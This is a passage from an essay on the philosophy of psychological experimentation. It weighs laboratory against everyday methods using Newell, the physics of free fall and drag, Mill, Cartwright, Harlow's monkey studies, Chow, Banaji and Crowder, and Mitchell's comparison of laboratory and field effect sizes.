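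Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that perform the experimental task, including the control structure that determines which operation comes next. They could study one complex task, such as chess, until they understood all of it. Or they could write a single program that performs many different experimental tasks. All three would limit researchers' freedom to choose new auxiliary assumptions for each result. Newell cited Donald Dansereau's model of mental multiplication as an example of what he wanted. Dansereau estimated the model's memory and operation times in separate small experiments and did not adjust them to fit the multiplication data.

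Newell admitted that he was caricaturing his colleagues, and his evidence was mostly his own impression of the literature. The history of the digit experiment supports him on decay and interference, which psychologists were still disputing fifty years later. But two-way tests do rule out some claims. Nobody who accepts Sternberg's data can hold that people search four digits as fast as one, and later theories have to be consistent with that result.

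### Sampling a whole space of experiments

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, think that Newell's complaint still holds and propose a different remedy. Researchers would list the ways in which experiments on a question can vary, such as the task, incentives, time allowed and participants. Each is a dimension of a "design space", and every possible experiment is a point in it. In an ordinary study, researchers test one or a few points and use their theory to judge how far the result extends. Almaatouq and colleagues would sample points across the space and look for theories that predict the results of experiments nobody has yet run. They regard such predictions as risky in Meehl's sense.

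These spaces grow quickly. With D features that can each be present or absent, there are 2^D possible experiments, which is 256 for eight features and more than a million for twenty. Researchers can therefore run only a sample. One method is to fit a statistical model to the first results, use it to choose the most informative experiments to run next, and then update the model.

In the 1970s Kahneman and Tversky identified gambles in which people departed from expected utility theory, which says that people weigh each outcome by its probability. Their prospect theory says that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and that they give small probabilities too much weight. In 2021 Peterson and colleagues analysed people's choices in more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. They found that both tendencies varied across the pairs, and that a model that allowed for this predicted choices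 better than prospect theory did. People's choices in Kahneman and Tversky's gambles were good evidence against expected utility theory, but they could not show where prospect theory would fail.

In a second example, a 2015 experiment found that cues people could not consciously see could still make them favour speed or accuracy. Baribault and colleagues then ran nearly 5,000 small experiments, varying 16 features that the original researchers had thought unimportant, such as the cue's colour. The cues had an effect only when people could see them.

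*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the proposal with commentaries and a reply from Almaatouq and colleagues. In their commentary, Kellen and colleagues denied that there was a general problem. They thought that separate experiments had built up a coherent body of knowledge about human memory, and that conflicting results may come from different phenomena. Almaatouq and colleagues conceded that memory research is one of the better cases, since its researchers share standard tasks, but replied that the usual approach gives researchers no way to tell which conflicts can be explained this way.

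Baron argued that single experiments are meant to show that an effect exists, not how general it is. The authors replied by citing Meehl's crud factor. If nearly every plausible effect exists somewhere to some degree, showing that one exists tells people little they didn't already have reason to believe. This reply is persuasive for vague directional predictions, but less so for experiments like Waugh and Norman's, where two theories made different predictions for the same comparison.

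Other commentators doubted that anyone could build the space. Amerio, Coucke and Cleeremans pointed out that researchers must first agree on what they are studying. They imagined two scientists who map the colour pink using different systems of primary colours. Translating between the systems is easy, but the maps still won't match if one scientist calls more shades pink than the other does. Almaatouq and colleagues replied, correctly, that single experiments have the same difficulty, but putting such studies on one map may make them look more comparable than they are.

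Gollwitzer and Prager's objection to randomly sampling experiments is the closest to Chow's argument. They argued that some experiments discriminate between theories much better than others, and that researchers should run those first. Almaatouq and colleagues do not rule this out, but they cite simulations by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman in which random sampling was a very robust way to find the truth compared with strategies such as seeking falsification or crucial experiments. One reason to take these simulations seriously is that the true theory may not be among those under test, and an experiment designed to separate two false theories may not reveal that both are false.

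But sampling helps only if the theories predict different results in some of the experiments that could be sampled. The serial model and the capacity-sharing model would predict the same response times in thousands of memory-search experiments, even if researchers varied the digits, participants and set sizes. To tell the models apart, researchers would first have to work out what else they imply.

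## Gravity in a near-vacuum and the isolation of causes

Defenders of artificial experiments often appeal to physics. Banaji and Crowder, in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, asked readers to imagine "physics without vacuums, or chemistry without test tubes", and saw no reason to treat the psychology of memory differently. Physicists learned about gravity partly by dropping objects in a vacuum, and nobody thinks less of the results because objects ordinarily fall through air. This comparison is a good answer to critics who dismiss a task simply for being artificial. But it does not support Chow's stronger claim that a test should differ from the phenomenon, and psychologists can use it only if the causes they study behave enough like gravity.

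### Why physicists remove the air

A dropped hammer lands before a dropped feather. Aristotle's explanation was that heavy things naturally fall faster. *How did Galileo discover the law of free fall?*, a page from the Indian science education centre HBCSE, describes Aristotle's broader theory, in which earth, water, air and fire have fixed positions in nature. The other explanation is that gravity accelerates everything equally and the air slows the feather. In a garden, both explanations predict that the hammer will land first. Without air, Aristotle's still predicts this, but the other predicts that they will land together.

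Vicovaro (2014), in *Intuitive physics of free fall*, recounts that Apollo 15 commander David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon, where there is almost no air. They fell with the same acceleration.

We can calculate how much the air matters. For a body of mass m falling at speed v through still air,

m dv/dt = mg − ½ρCAv².

The left side is mass times acceleration. On the right, mg is the body's weight, with g about 9.81 metres per second squared, and the other term is the drag. Drag depends on the density of the air ρ, the body's cross-sectional area A and a drag coefficient C, which reflects its shape. Dividing by m gives

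dv/dt = g − (ρCA / 2m)v².

In a vacuum ρ is zero, so the last term vanishes and mass no longer affects the fall. In air, drag slows a body more if it has little mass for its size.

Suppose someone drops two 10 cm balls from a height of 20 m, one of solid steel weighing 40 newtons (4.1 kg) and the other of polystyrene weighing 0.098 newtons (10 g). If the air has a density of 1.2 kg per cubic metre and the drag coefficient is 0.47, the drag on either ball at a speed of v metres per second is about 0.0022v² newtons. The drag on the polystyrene ball would equal its weight at 6.7 metres per second, its terminal speed u, so it never falls faster than that. The steel ball lands at nearly 20 metres per second, when the drag on it is only about 2 per cent of its weight.

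For a body that starts from rest, the time to fall a height h is

t = (u/g) arcosh(e^(gh/u²)), where u = √(2mg / ρCA)

and arcosh is the inverse hyperbolic cosine. Without air, the time is simply √(2h/g).

| Ball | Weight | Terminal speed | Time in air | Time without air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 40 N | 135 m/s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Polystyrene | 0.098 N | 6.7 m/s | 3.5 s | 2.0 s |

These figures ignore buoyancy, which would delay the polystyrene ball by about another tenth of a second.

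Watching things fall in ordinary life does not teach people that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate without air resistance. Vicovaro describes how the seventeenth-century astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli dropped two clay balls of the same size, one twice as heavy as the other, from about 85 metres. The heavier one landed 0.83 seconds earlier. Over a metre or two, the difference would have been close to zero. But when Vicovaro asked 50 psychology students to imagine dropping boxes of 20, 120 and 220 grams from heights of up to 2.25 metres, they expected the heavier boxes to be moving faster when they landed. Of the 25 who made their judgements without holding the box, only three correctly relied on height alone.

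Galileo had no vacuum pump. He rolled a bronze ball down a groove in a sloping board, which slowed the motion enough for him to time it with a flow of water, and found that the distance increased with the square of the time. A ball in free fall covers 2 metres in 0.64 seconds, but a ball rolling down a two-degree slope takes about 4 seconds, which is slow enough that drag hardly matters.

Galileo applied the result to falling bodies by treating a vertical drop as the steepest possible slope. This was correct for the relation between distance and time, but not for the rate of acceleration. Because a rolling ball also has to start spinning, it accelerates down a slope with a flat surface at only five-sevenths of the rate at which it would slide without friction. Calculating g from the rolling ball without allowing for this would give about 7.0 m/s² instead of 9.8 m/s². The slope made the motion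 measurable, but it also introduced an auxiliary assumption that a straight drop does not need.

### An unnatural setting for an ordinary fall

The psychologist Kurt Lewin used Galileo's physics to criticize his own field in *The Conflict Between Aristotelian and Galileian Modes of Thought in Contemporary Psychology* (1931). He pointed out that the law of falling bodies describes an unhindered fall, which hardly ever happens except as an approximation in experiments. The law does not state that bodies often fall this way. How often an event occurs therefore has no bearing on whether it obeys a law.

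Lewin thought psychologists still reasoned as Aristotle had. In Spinuzzi's (2017) summary, Lewin objected that they divided cases into common and unusual, took whatever was common to children of a certain age as the fundamental character of that age, and did not count an exception against a law if it was rare enough. He wanted psychological laws that hold without exception.

Lewin's argument answers Neisser's complaint that laboratory settings and materials have few counterparts in everyday life. A vacuum chamber has almost none, yet physicists used falls in a vacuum to discover a regularity that holds for every falling body. Removing the air made the setting unnatural, but it also revealed the regularity, which the air had hidden. A critic of the digit experiment therefore needs a stronger objection than that nobody listens to monotonous strings of digits at home.

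The same example also counts against Chow's stronger claim. A feather falling in a chamber is an instance of the phenomenon that prompted the two explanations, and the test discriminates between them extremely well. It differs from a fall in the garden only in the absence of air, and the explanations make different predictions about how a feather falls without air.

Chow could reply that removing the air is a large enough difference. But then his rule requires only a difference where the theories disagree. Keeping everything else the same was an advantage, because physicists who drop a feather in the chamber don't have to correct for spin, as they would if they rolled a ball down a slope instead.

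### From the chamber back to the garden

The result from the chamber is false as a prediction about gardens, where hammers and feathers do not land together. Physicists use the chamber to learn what gravity contributes to the motion, and they rely on two further pieces of knowledge to apply this to the garden.

Gravity pulls just as hard in air as in a vacuum, and forces combine by addition, taking their directions into account. When the polystyrene ball is falling at 5 metres per second, gravity contributes a downward acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared and drag an upward one of 5.5, so the ball accelerates downward at 4.3. Physicists can measure the drag separately, by holding a ball still in a wind tunnel, and then predict how a ball will fall through air without having observed that fall.

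John Stuart Mill discussed this kind of reasoning in *A System of Logic* (1843). He used the term "composition of causes" for cases where the joint effect of several causes is the sum of their separate effects. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill contrasted this with chemistry, where the properties of water can't be worked out by adding those of the hydrogen and oxygen that form it.

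This makes chemistry an awkward choice for Banaji and Crowder, who opened their article with a parable in which an "everyday chemistry movement" wants chemists to leave their test tubes and study rising dough, curdling sauces and rusting armour. The parable is persuasive about test tubes, since a chemist can combine two substances in one and observe what they form. But it doesn't support the further idea that psychologists can study causes one at a time and then add up the results, because in Mill's chemical cases researchers have to study the combination itself.

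In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright uses the term "capacity" for what gravity retains from one setting to another. A capacity is a stable tendency that a cause has even when other causes mask its effect. Aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches, even though some people still have a headache after taking it. On her account, the result of an experiment that removes every other cause applies outside the laboratory only if the cause has a stable capacity. The experiment cannot establish this on its own, because it doesn't show how the cause behaves when other causes are present.

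Cartwright is less confident than most physicists about how far such knowledge extends. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she borrowed an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which the wind blows a thousand-dollar bill around a square in Vienna. No physicist can predict where the bill will land. Most would say that the usual laws still govern it and that they only lack detailed measurements of the wind. Cartwright thinks we have little evidence for this, because nobody has a model that fits the case. The disagreement need not affect the polystyrene ball, but even that standard example assumes still air.

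### Do psychological causes combine like forces?

Waugh and Norman used a rule for combining causes, their formula for recall from two memory stores. But the formula assumes that the stores are independent. Physicists can also measure drag separately, while Waugh and Norman had no such measurement of each store.

Other results suggest that causes of forgetting change one another's effects. In Altmann and Schunn's account of the digit experiment, old items interfere less with new ones as the old items decay. A psychologist who measured interference when little decay had occurred, and then added a separate estimate of decay, would therefore predict too much forgetting. The two effects might still combine by a simple rule other than addition, but researchers would have to vary both causes together to find it.

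Mill expected psychology to include both kinds of case. He thought some mental states are sums of simpler ones, while others arise from simpler ones as water arises from hydrogen and oxygen. His example of the second kind was the colours of the spectrum, which look white when they follow one another quickly enough, a result nobody would expect from seeing the colours separately.

Economists have met a similar difficulty. As Jimenez-Buedo and Guala recount in *Artificiality, Reactivity, and Demand Effects in Experimental Economics*, Vernon Smith and Charles Plott, who pioneered laboratory experiments in economics, argued in the 1970s and 1980s that experiments are valuable mainly as tests of theories. They held that a theory that fails in the laboratory is unsatisfactory because it isn't universally valid, and Lewin would have agreed. Jimenez-Buedo and Guala reply that this argument has limited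 appeal in economics, which does not aim at universal laws. If an economist claims only that people behave a certain way in certain markets, a failure in a laboratory without those markets may not count against the claim.

A single-cause experiment can still test a theory. Waugh and Norman could refute a theory in which only time matters without knowing how interference combines with other causes, though they would need to know this to predict how many names a guest will forget at a particular party.

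### Isolation and alteration

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the cause under study still operates in the laboratory. Pumping the air out of a chamber doesn't change gravity, so a body inside still falls. But a bird needs air to fly, so pumping out the air doesn't isolate its flight, and observations in the chamber couldn't test a theory of how birds fly.

John Greenwood distinguished isolation from alteration in social psychology experiments in 1982, and Chow discusses the distinction in a note to his 1987 paper. Isolation removes other causes and leaves the phenomenon intact, and Greenwood regarded this artificiality as essential to experiments. Alteration turns the phenomenon into a different one. Greenwood thought that social experiments risk alteration because a social act depends partly on what it means to people and on the relationship between them. An experimenter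 has to reproduce that meaning while removing what usually accompanies it, and may fail. For example, a psychologist studying how people react when a friend betrays a secret might use a stranger instead, to exclude the effects of shared history. The experiment would then study reactions to a stranger revealing a secret, because there is no friendship to betray.

Chow accepted what Greenwood wrote about isolation. He thought Greenwood's position on alteration was close to Neisser's and that his own replies about ecological validity still applied, but they don't seem to. Chow had argued that evidence need not resemble the phenomenon and that ecological validity is a property of theories. Greenwood could accept both points and still ask whether the process in the laboratory is the one the theory is about. Wet leaves are evidence of rain because the same rain falls on the leaves and the road,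 however different the two look. Wet leaves in a greenhouse with a sprinkler would not be useful evidence of rain, even though evidence need not resemble the phenomenon.

In another note to the same paper, Chow makes a criticism much like Greenwood's. Stanley Milgram told people in his obedience experiments to act as teachers and punish a learner's mistakes by pressing a key. Milgram regarded each key press as harming the learner, but a participant who believed the cover story might have regarded it as helping the learner to learn. Chow says it is therefore unclear why people obeyed. His complaint is that the act meant something different to the participants than to Milgram, and such a difference can lead an experiment to study something other than what its author intended.

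How closely an experiment resembles real life is a poor guide to whether it has altered the phenomenon it studies. Brown, in *The Methods of Kurt Lewin*, gives examples from Lewin's psychology. One embarrassed child blushes and another becomes loud and assertive, so behaviour that looks quite different can have the same origin. Acted emotion looks like real emotion but may have a different origin. A lifelike scene in a laboratory could therefore alter the phenomenon more than a list of digits does. Brown also reports that the Gestalt psychologists, with whom Lewin worked, thought nobody could determine the significance of an act without knowing its setting. Lewin's admiration for Galileo therefore did not commit him to removing as much of the setting as possible.

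The Dictator Game, a standard experiment in economics, shows how hard it can be to tell isolation from alteration. A participant receives, say, 20 euros and may give any part of it to an anonymous stranger. Jimenez-Buedo and Guala report that about half of participants give something and that the average gift is about a fifth of the money. Some economists take this as a measure of generosity, isolated from reputation and any hope of getting something back. Others think that people give because the experiment is so obviously about giving. In 2008 Nicholas Bardsley also let participants take money from the stranger, and a significant number took money.

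This result shows that the size of the gift depends on which other choices are available, so economists can't apply a value measured in one setting to another, the way physicists can with g. It does not prove that the original gifts were insincere, since the option of taking money may also change what people consider fair.

Bardsley (2005), in *Experimental economics and the artificiality of alteration*, considered the general objection that social experiments produce phenomena different from the ones they are meant to investigate. Better equipment will not answer this objection if it is conceptual. He concluded that it undermines some experiments meant to reproduce features of real societies, and that it gives a plausible reason to think laboratory economics must be less conclusive than natural science, but he rejected more sweeping scepticism. This middle position seems right, because the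 objection is much stronger for betrayal, which by definition involves friendship, than for short-term memory, since forgetting a name does not have to happen at a party.

### Cupcakes at home and in the laboratory

A laboratory may add causes as well as remove them, even when the phenomenon still occurs there. In a study of how children keep track of time, published in 1985, Stephen Ceci and Urie Bronfenbrenner asked children aged 10 and 14 to take cupcakes out of an oven or disconnect a battery charger after 30 minutes. Some waited in their own homes and others in a university laboratory. They could play a video game while they waited, and observers recorded how often they looked at the clock.

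At home, the children typically looked at the clock often in the first few minutes, seldom in the middle and often again near the end. Ceci and Bronfenbrenner thought the children used the early looks to check their own sense of time against the clock, and could concentrate on the game once they trusted it. In the laboratory, children looked at the clock more often overall, and instead of following this U-shaped pattern, they generally checked it more frequently as the deadline approached.

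Anyone who had run only the laboratory half of the study might have concluded that children of these ages don't use the more efficient strategy. The study does what Thorndike asked of his critic by identifying a concrete difference between children's behaviour in an artificial setting and in a natural one. It does not show which feature of the laboratory caused the difference. The children may have been anxious in an unfamiliar building, or less willing to trust their sense of time there. If anxiety only added looks and left the strategy unchanged, it would be like drag, and a researcher could in principle subtract its effect. But if anxious children gave up the strategy, the laboratory had altered what the researchers wanted to study.

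The two psychologists returned to the subject in *On the demise of everyday memory* (1991), one of the replies to Banaji and Crowder. They objected to comparing mental behaviour with inert chemical processes. They argued that living beings actively modify, select and create their surroundings as well as adapting to them. A guest who expects to forget names may ask for them again, write them down or stay at home, whereas a falling feather cannot change or choose the conditions in which it falls.

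This difference is real, but it does not make isolation impossible. A skydiver who spreads her arms falls more slowly than one who dives head first, and she can also open a parachute. Gravity acts on her as it acts on a hammer, and the drag equation holds throughout her fall, but we cannot use it to predict when she will land without knowing what she will do. Similarly, an experiment may correctly describe how people forget digits when they cannot take notes, yet give a poor estimate of how often they forget appointments, because most people have calendars to remind them.

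In his 1991 reply, Neisser suggested that biology was a better model for psychology than physics or chemistry. Banaji and Crowder had already rejected a biological model two years earlier, when they answered Bruce's proposal that psychologists should consider what memory is for in evolutionary terms. They thought evolution was far too slow to model how human memory works, and that if adaptation meant learning instead, laboratory psychologists such as Pavlov and Thorndike had started from that idea long before. This is a fair response to Bruce, but it does not answer the point that people choose and change their surroundings, which they do within a single afternoon. Banaji and Crowder also accepted that some parts of biology, such as the study of social behaviour in primates, need observation in natural settings, and denied only that anyone had shown the same for memory.

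Banaji and Crowder described science as a search for invariant mechanisms. Ceci and Bronfenbrenner agreed, but added that the processes such principles govern may vary, and that researchers need both laboratories and real settings to find out how. The drag equation supports their point, because the same principle gives fall times of 2.0 seconds for one ball and 3.5 for another. An equivalent principle for clock-watching would have to use measurable features of a child and a room to predict how often the child will check the clock. Comparing two kinds of setting showed that such a principle is needed, but did not establish what it is.

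## What can be carried from the laboratory to the world

Psychologists can apply two things from the laboratory to the world. One is a finding that a treatment has an effect of about a certain size, and the other is a theory that the finding supports. The theory of gravity still applies in ordinary air, even though the vacuum-chamber finding that a hammer and a feather land together does not. A finding can also be useful without a theory. For decades before anyone knew how aspirin worked, doctors prescribed it because it relieved pain. Someone who complains that a laboratory result "doesn't generalize" could mean the finding or the theory, and the two complaints need different evidence.

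### Mook's defence and Harlow's monkeys

Mook's 1983 defence of experiments that nobody means to generalize rests on four uses of artificial settings. Mook thought that an experimenter may want to do any of the following:

- Find out whether something can happen, rather than whether it usually does. If one student learns to repeat back 80 digits after months of practice, memory span has no fixed limit of seven, however few people ever try this.
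- Check a theory's prediction about what ought to happen in the laboratory, as Waugh and Norman did with their digits.
- Show how powerful a phenomenon is by producing it where conditions ought to prevent it. If people favour their own group even when they know that a coin toss decided who was in it, the tendency must be strong.
- Create conditions that have no counterpart in ordinary life, such as a fall without air.

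One of Mook's examples was Harry Harlow's research on infant monkeys. According to a common theory at the time, infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them. Food reduces hunger, so the mother becomes rewarding through her association with food. Harlow (1958) thought this explanation was inadequate because drives acquired by association fade fairly quickly once the association ends, whereas people's affection for their mothers lasts long after their mothers stop feeding them.

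In the wild, an infant monkey's mother both feeds it and gives it something soft to cling to, so its attachment to her fits both the theory that attachment comes from feeding and the theory that contact matters more. Harlow separated the two causes by giving infants two artificial mothers, one of bare wire mesh and one covered in terry cloth. Some infants got their milk from the wire mother and others from the cloth one. He then frightened them with strange objects, including a mechanical teddy bear that beat a drum. In *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959), Harlow reported that the infants overwhelmingly went to the cloth mother for comfort, whichever one had fed them, and that this preference grew stronger with time.

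Harlow had monkeys choose between wire and cloth mothers, a choice no monkey faces in the jungle, and he did not claim to predict what wild monkeys would do if offered it. In a passage that Banaji and Crowder quote, Mook writes that Harlow's conclusion was that "the hunger-reduction interpretation of mother love would not work". Mook adds that if anything in the study has external validity, it is this theoretical point and not the findings.

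Mook's reading seems right. If a theory says that feeding is what attaches infants to their mothers wherever they live, one laboratory where this doesn't happen is enough to refute it. But Harlow's experiment does not refute the weaker theory that feeding adds something to attachment in ordinary monkey families, much as Waugh and Norman's data did not refute a theory in which time matters a little. Harlow also wanted to draw a conclusion about life outside the laboratory, since his remark about lasting affection concerned human beings. To do so, he had to assume that monkeys and people become attached in similar ways, and that raising a monkey with dummies isolates attachment without altering it.

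### Practical and theory-testing experiments

Chow's division between practical and theory-testing experiments follows the same line between findings and theories. The table compares the two examples that Chow uses.

| | Practical experiment | Theory-testing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the phonic method improve reading? | Why do drivers sometimes notice a red light only after passing it? |
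| What the experimenter varies | The teaching method itself | A condition derived from the theory, such as the kind of cue |
| What the experimenter measures | Reading skill | How many items people can report from a brief display |
| How others follow it up | They repeat the same experiment | They test another implication of the theory |
| Size of the effect | Can matter | Irrelevant, according to Chow |

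In the theory that Chow discusses for the red light, the eyes register far more than a person can report, and a visual store holds this raw information for up to half a second. Psychologists test the theory by showing people an array of items for an instant. In one condition, people report as many items as they can. In the other, they report only the items specified by a cue, such as those in one row. If the store exists, people should report a larger share of the cued items than of the full array, and this advantage should disappear within half a second. The advantage should also appear when the cue specifies a position, colour or size, but not when it specifies a category such as "digits", because the stored information has not yet been classified. Chow thinks this task can test the theory even though it looks nothing like driving.

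Practical experiments are different because the researcher tests the thing that people will use. Chow, following Mook, compares them to early agricultural research, in which an experimenter spread fertilizer on some plots to see whether it improved the yield. The soil and seed had to represent those of the farms in question, and to learn whether the fertilizer worked elsewhere, the experimenter had to repeat the trial there. Chow argues that repeating an experiment does not make a theory more general. Anyone who doubts that the theory applies to a new situation needs a theoretical reason, which should lead to a new prediction and so to a different experiment.

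Thorndike made the same demand of his critic, and it is fair. But the division suits conclusions better than experiments, because one trial can support both a practical conclusion and a theoretical one. If children taught by the phonic method read better, the result is useful to schools and is also evidence for any theory of reading that predicted it. Only the practical conclusion requires that the trial take place in classrooms like those where teachers will use the method.

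Chow's view that effect size is irrelevant to theory-testing is harder to accept. It holds only when a theory predicts merely that two conditions will differ, and Meehl complained that such predictions are too easy to get right. Effect size also matters for deciding how much of ordinary life a theory explains.

### A true theory that explains little

Chow holds that ecological validity is a property of theories, not experiments. The example of the driver at the red light shows why a theory can be proposed to explain an everyday event, and then confirmed in the laboratory, yet still lack ecological validity.

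Suppose the experiments establish that the visual store exists and lasts half a second. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 7 metres in that time, so the store can explain how a driver recovers the light from raw visual information only if she starts attending to that information within about 7 metres of losing sight of the light. If most drivers who run red lights realize it much further on, or see the light at once but think it applies to another lane, the store explains very few of these cases, even though every driver has one.

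Forgotten names raise the same problem. Suppose 100 party guests cannot recall the name of the first stranger they met. Sixty never heard it over the music, 25 heard it but were thinking about what to say next, and 15 forgot it because later names interfered with it. The interference theory could pass every digit experiment and still explain only 15 of the 100 cases. More digit experiments would not reveal this, because they present the digits without loud music. Researchers would have to study parties, for instance by asking guests to repeat each name as soon as they hear it.

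Chow therefore overlooks a use for the phenomenon itself. A single forgotten name is not evidence for one theory over another if both fit it, but a close study of many forgotten names can show how often each theory's mechanism is at work. Laboratory tests can establish that a mechanism exists and what it does, but they don't by themselves show how much of what people do in ordinary life it accounts for.

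### Lifelike methods and general results

Banaji and Crowder classified research by how lifelike its methods are and how well its results generalize. They thought of both as matters of degree, but a two-by-two table is enough for their argument.

| | Results generalize | Results do not generalize |
|---|---|---|
| **Lifelike method** | The best case | A study of memory for a bicycle tour |
| **Artificial method** | Expanding practice intervals; speaking time and memory span | The worst case |

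Nobody disputes that everyday methods with general conclusions are the best case, or that contrived methods with conclusions that don't generalize are the worst. The disagreement is over whether to prefer everyday methods when their conclusions don't generalize or contrived methods when theirs do. Banaji and Crowder would accept contrived methods whenever they produce general enough conclusions.

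Banaji and Crowder's examples of lifelike methods include a study by Bruce and Read. Bruce kept records during a 47-day bicycle tour of Scandinavia, and about three months later his wife estimated how often each of 27 kinds of event had occurred, such as posting a card. Her estimates were better than those of people who had not been on the trip. She also reported that she counted individual memories of rare events and relied on a general impression for common ones. Banaji and Crowder thought that the study taught psychologists almost nothing and that her account of her own memory could not be trusted. But they also suspected that a laboratory version would have given very similar results. That weakens their objection that the study's results don't generalize, because similar results in the laboratory would suggest that they do. Their better objection is that the study could not distinguish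 between explanations.

Their examples of successful artificial research are stronger. In 1978 Landauer and Bjork had people memorize pairs of items, including made-up first and last names, from a computer screen. They repeated some pairs and varied the gaps between repetitions. People later remembered much more when the gaps grew longer each time. The explanation is that a repetition helps most when someone is about to forget, and each repetition slows later forgetting, so the next one can wait longer. A student learning vocabulary might test herself on a word after one minute, then after five, then after twenty.

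Here people mainly carry over the finding. The student can use the schedule without knowing why it works, but she then assumes that it will work for vocabulary as it did for invented names, and over the weeks before an examination as it did over the delays in the experiment.

In the other example, people carry over a theory. Baddeley, Thomson and Buchanan reported in 1975 that people can repeat back fewer words in order if the words take longer to say, even when the number of letters, syllables and speech sounds is the same. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people can hold as many digits as they can say in two seconds. If English digit names take 0.30 seconds each and Welsh ones 0.36, the memory spans will be

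2 / 0.30 = 6.7 digits in English and 2 / 0.36 = 5.6 digits in Welsh.

Welsh digit names take longer to say than English ones. Ellis and Hennelly reasoned in 1980 that Welsh schoolchildren should therefore score lower than English ones on the parts of intelligence tests that measure digit span, but not on the other parts. Banaji and Crowder report that field investigations confirmed this prediction.

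The prediction was risky because worse schooling or lower general ability would probably have reduced the children's other scores too. The evidence also counts against Chow's stronger claim about resemblance, because it came from schoolchildren and ordinary intelligence tests and still discriminated between explanations.

Banaji and Crowder also argue that the many uncontrolled factors in one natural setting prevent researchers from generalizing from it to another. They are right that real situations vary widely, but this variation also makes it uncertain whether a laboratory result will hold in any of them. The word-length result applied to Welsh children because researchers had identified the feature that mattered, speaking time, and could measure it in a classroom as well as in a laboratory.

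Banaji and Crowder agree that psychologists should test such applications diligently. They describe Sachs's 1967 finding that people soon forget the wording of a text but remember its gist. A year later, Wanner gave people what they took to be the instructions for an experiment, then unexpectedly tested them on one of the sentences. The effect was even clearer than in Sachs's study.

### How often laboratory and field effects agree

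Two successful examples cannot show how often laboratory findings hold elsewhere. In 1999 Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman tried to estimate this with meta-analyses, which combine many studies of one topic into an average effect. They found 21 meta-analyses that gave separate averages for laboratory and field studies, which yielded 38 pairs of effects. The laboratory and field effects had a correlation of 0.73, and the researchers concluded that psychologists had been discovering "truth, not triviality" in the laboratory.

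Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. Not all the comparisons were strictly between laboratory and field. Some were between artificial and real groups, for example, or between forgiveness of imaginary and real offences.

Without one extreme pair, the correlation was 0.71, almost the same as before. Topics with large effects in the laboratory therefore tended to have large effects in the field, but the effects were not necessarily the same size. If every field effect were exactly half its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would still be 1.

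Mitchell therefore also examined direction and size. In 30 of 215 comparisons, or 14 per cent, the effect changed direction between the laboratory and the field. One reversal concerned how students' scores on multiple-choice tests depend on the kind of test they expect. Across the comparisons, the average effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.17 in both settings, and the average difference between the settings was 0.01. But the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, so a laboratory effect could easily differ from its field counterpart by as much as the average effect.

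The table gives Mitchell's results for the three largest fields of psychology in his data and for laboratory effects of different sizes. Industrial-organizational psychology is the study of people at work.

| Laboratory effects | Comparisons | Correlation with field effects | Changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial-organizational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
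| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Personality psychology | 22 | 0.83 | 5% |
| Small effects (0.20 or less) | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium effects (above 0.20, up to 0.40) | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large effects (above 0.40) | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |

The research on work raised the overall correlation a good deal. Without it, the correlation was 0.55. The extreme pair that Mitchell left out came from a study of imaginary and real groups, and including it lowers the correlation for social psychology from 0.53 to 0.29. The correlation for developmental psychology was negative, but Jarrett (2012), in *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?*, rightly warned against concluding much from three comparisons.

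Some of the reversals are probably due to chance. When a true effect is close to zero, sampling error alone will often give the laboratory and field averages opposite signs. Social psychologists had also studied more small effects than researchers on work had, which Mitchell thinks partly explains their poorer record. It doesn't explain all of it, because even among small laboratory effects the correlation was lower in social psychology (0.30) than in research on work (0.53).

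Mitchell suggests that psychologists who study work may do better because they distrust laboratory studies and expect colleagues to challenge them, or because they choose effects that others have already found to be robust. He doubts that their topics are simpler, since both fields study behaviour in complex social settings. Another possible explanation comes from Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982), who argued in *External validity is more than skin deep* that generalization depends on what participants take the setting and their own actions to mean, rather than on how realistic the setting looks. A simulated job interview may look no more realistic than a laboratory study of prejudice, but participants may find it easier to treat as real. Mitchell's comparisons cannot test this, because he did not classify studies by what they meant to participants.

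Researchers had often cited the 1999 study as a reason to expect a new laboratory finding to generalize, but Mitchell's figures give much less support to this practice. The correlation was 0.97 for research on organizational behaviour and only 0.28 for comparisons focused on gender, so an average for all of psychology is a poor guide to any one finding. Someone deciding whether to pay for a new programme also needs to know the likely size and direction of its effect, which the correlation does not give.

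### Why agreement is not a test of theories

These comparisons show how well findings carry over, but they don't test the theories behind the findings. For example, the steel and polystyrene balls land together in a vacuum but 1.5 seconds apart in air. A reviewer conducting a survey like Mitchell's would have to record that the laboratory result had failed in the field, although the theory of gravity and drag correctly predicts both results.

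Agreement between laboratory and real-world effects can be just as uninformative. When introductions go on for longer at a steady pace, more time passes and more people are introduced, so decay and interference both predict more forgetting, in a laboratory as well as at a party. The effects in the two places could therefore agree perfectly without favouring either theory.

The sample also leaves out some of the best theoretical experiments, because a meta-analysis can compare laboratory and field effects only when researchers have measured both. The experiment in which monkeys chose between wire and cloth mothers, for example, has no counterpart in the wild.

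Mitchell accepts Mook's defence of such experiments but also quotes Mook's remark that findings are ultimately interesting because "they help us understand everyday life". Mitchell concludes that studying small, manageable effects is justified if it eventually produces theories that explain and predict behaviour outside the laboratory. This is a better standard than agreement between laboratory and real-world effects, because a theory can meet it by correctly predicting that the two will differ.

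### Four kinds of economic experiment

Economists have lately moved away from the laboratory. The share of laboratory experiments in the *American Economic Review* has more than halved since 2000, according to *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026). John List is a leading advocate of natural field experiments, which study people in their everyday activities without their knowledge, but he thinks abandoning the laboratory would be a mistake.

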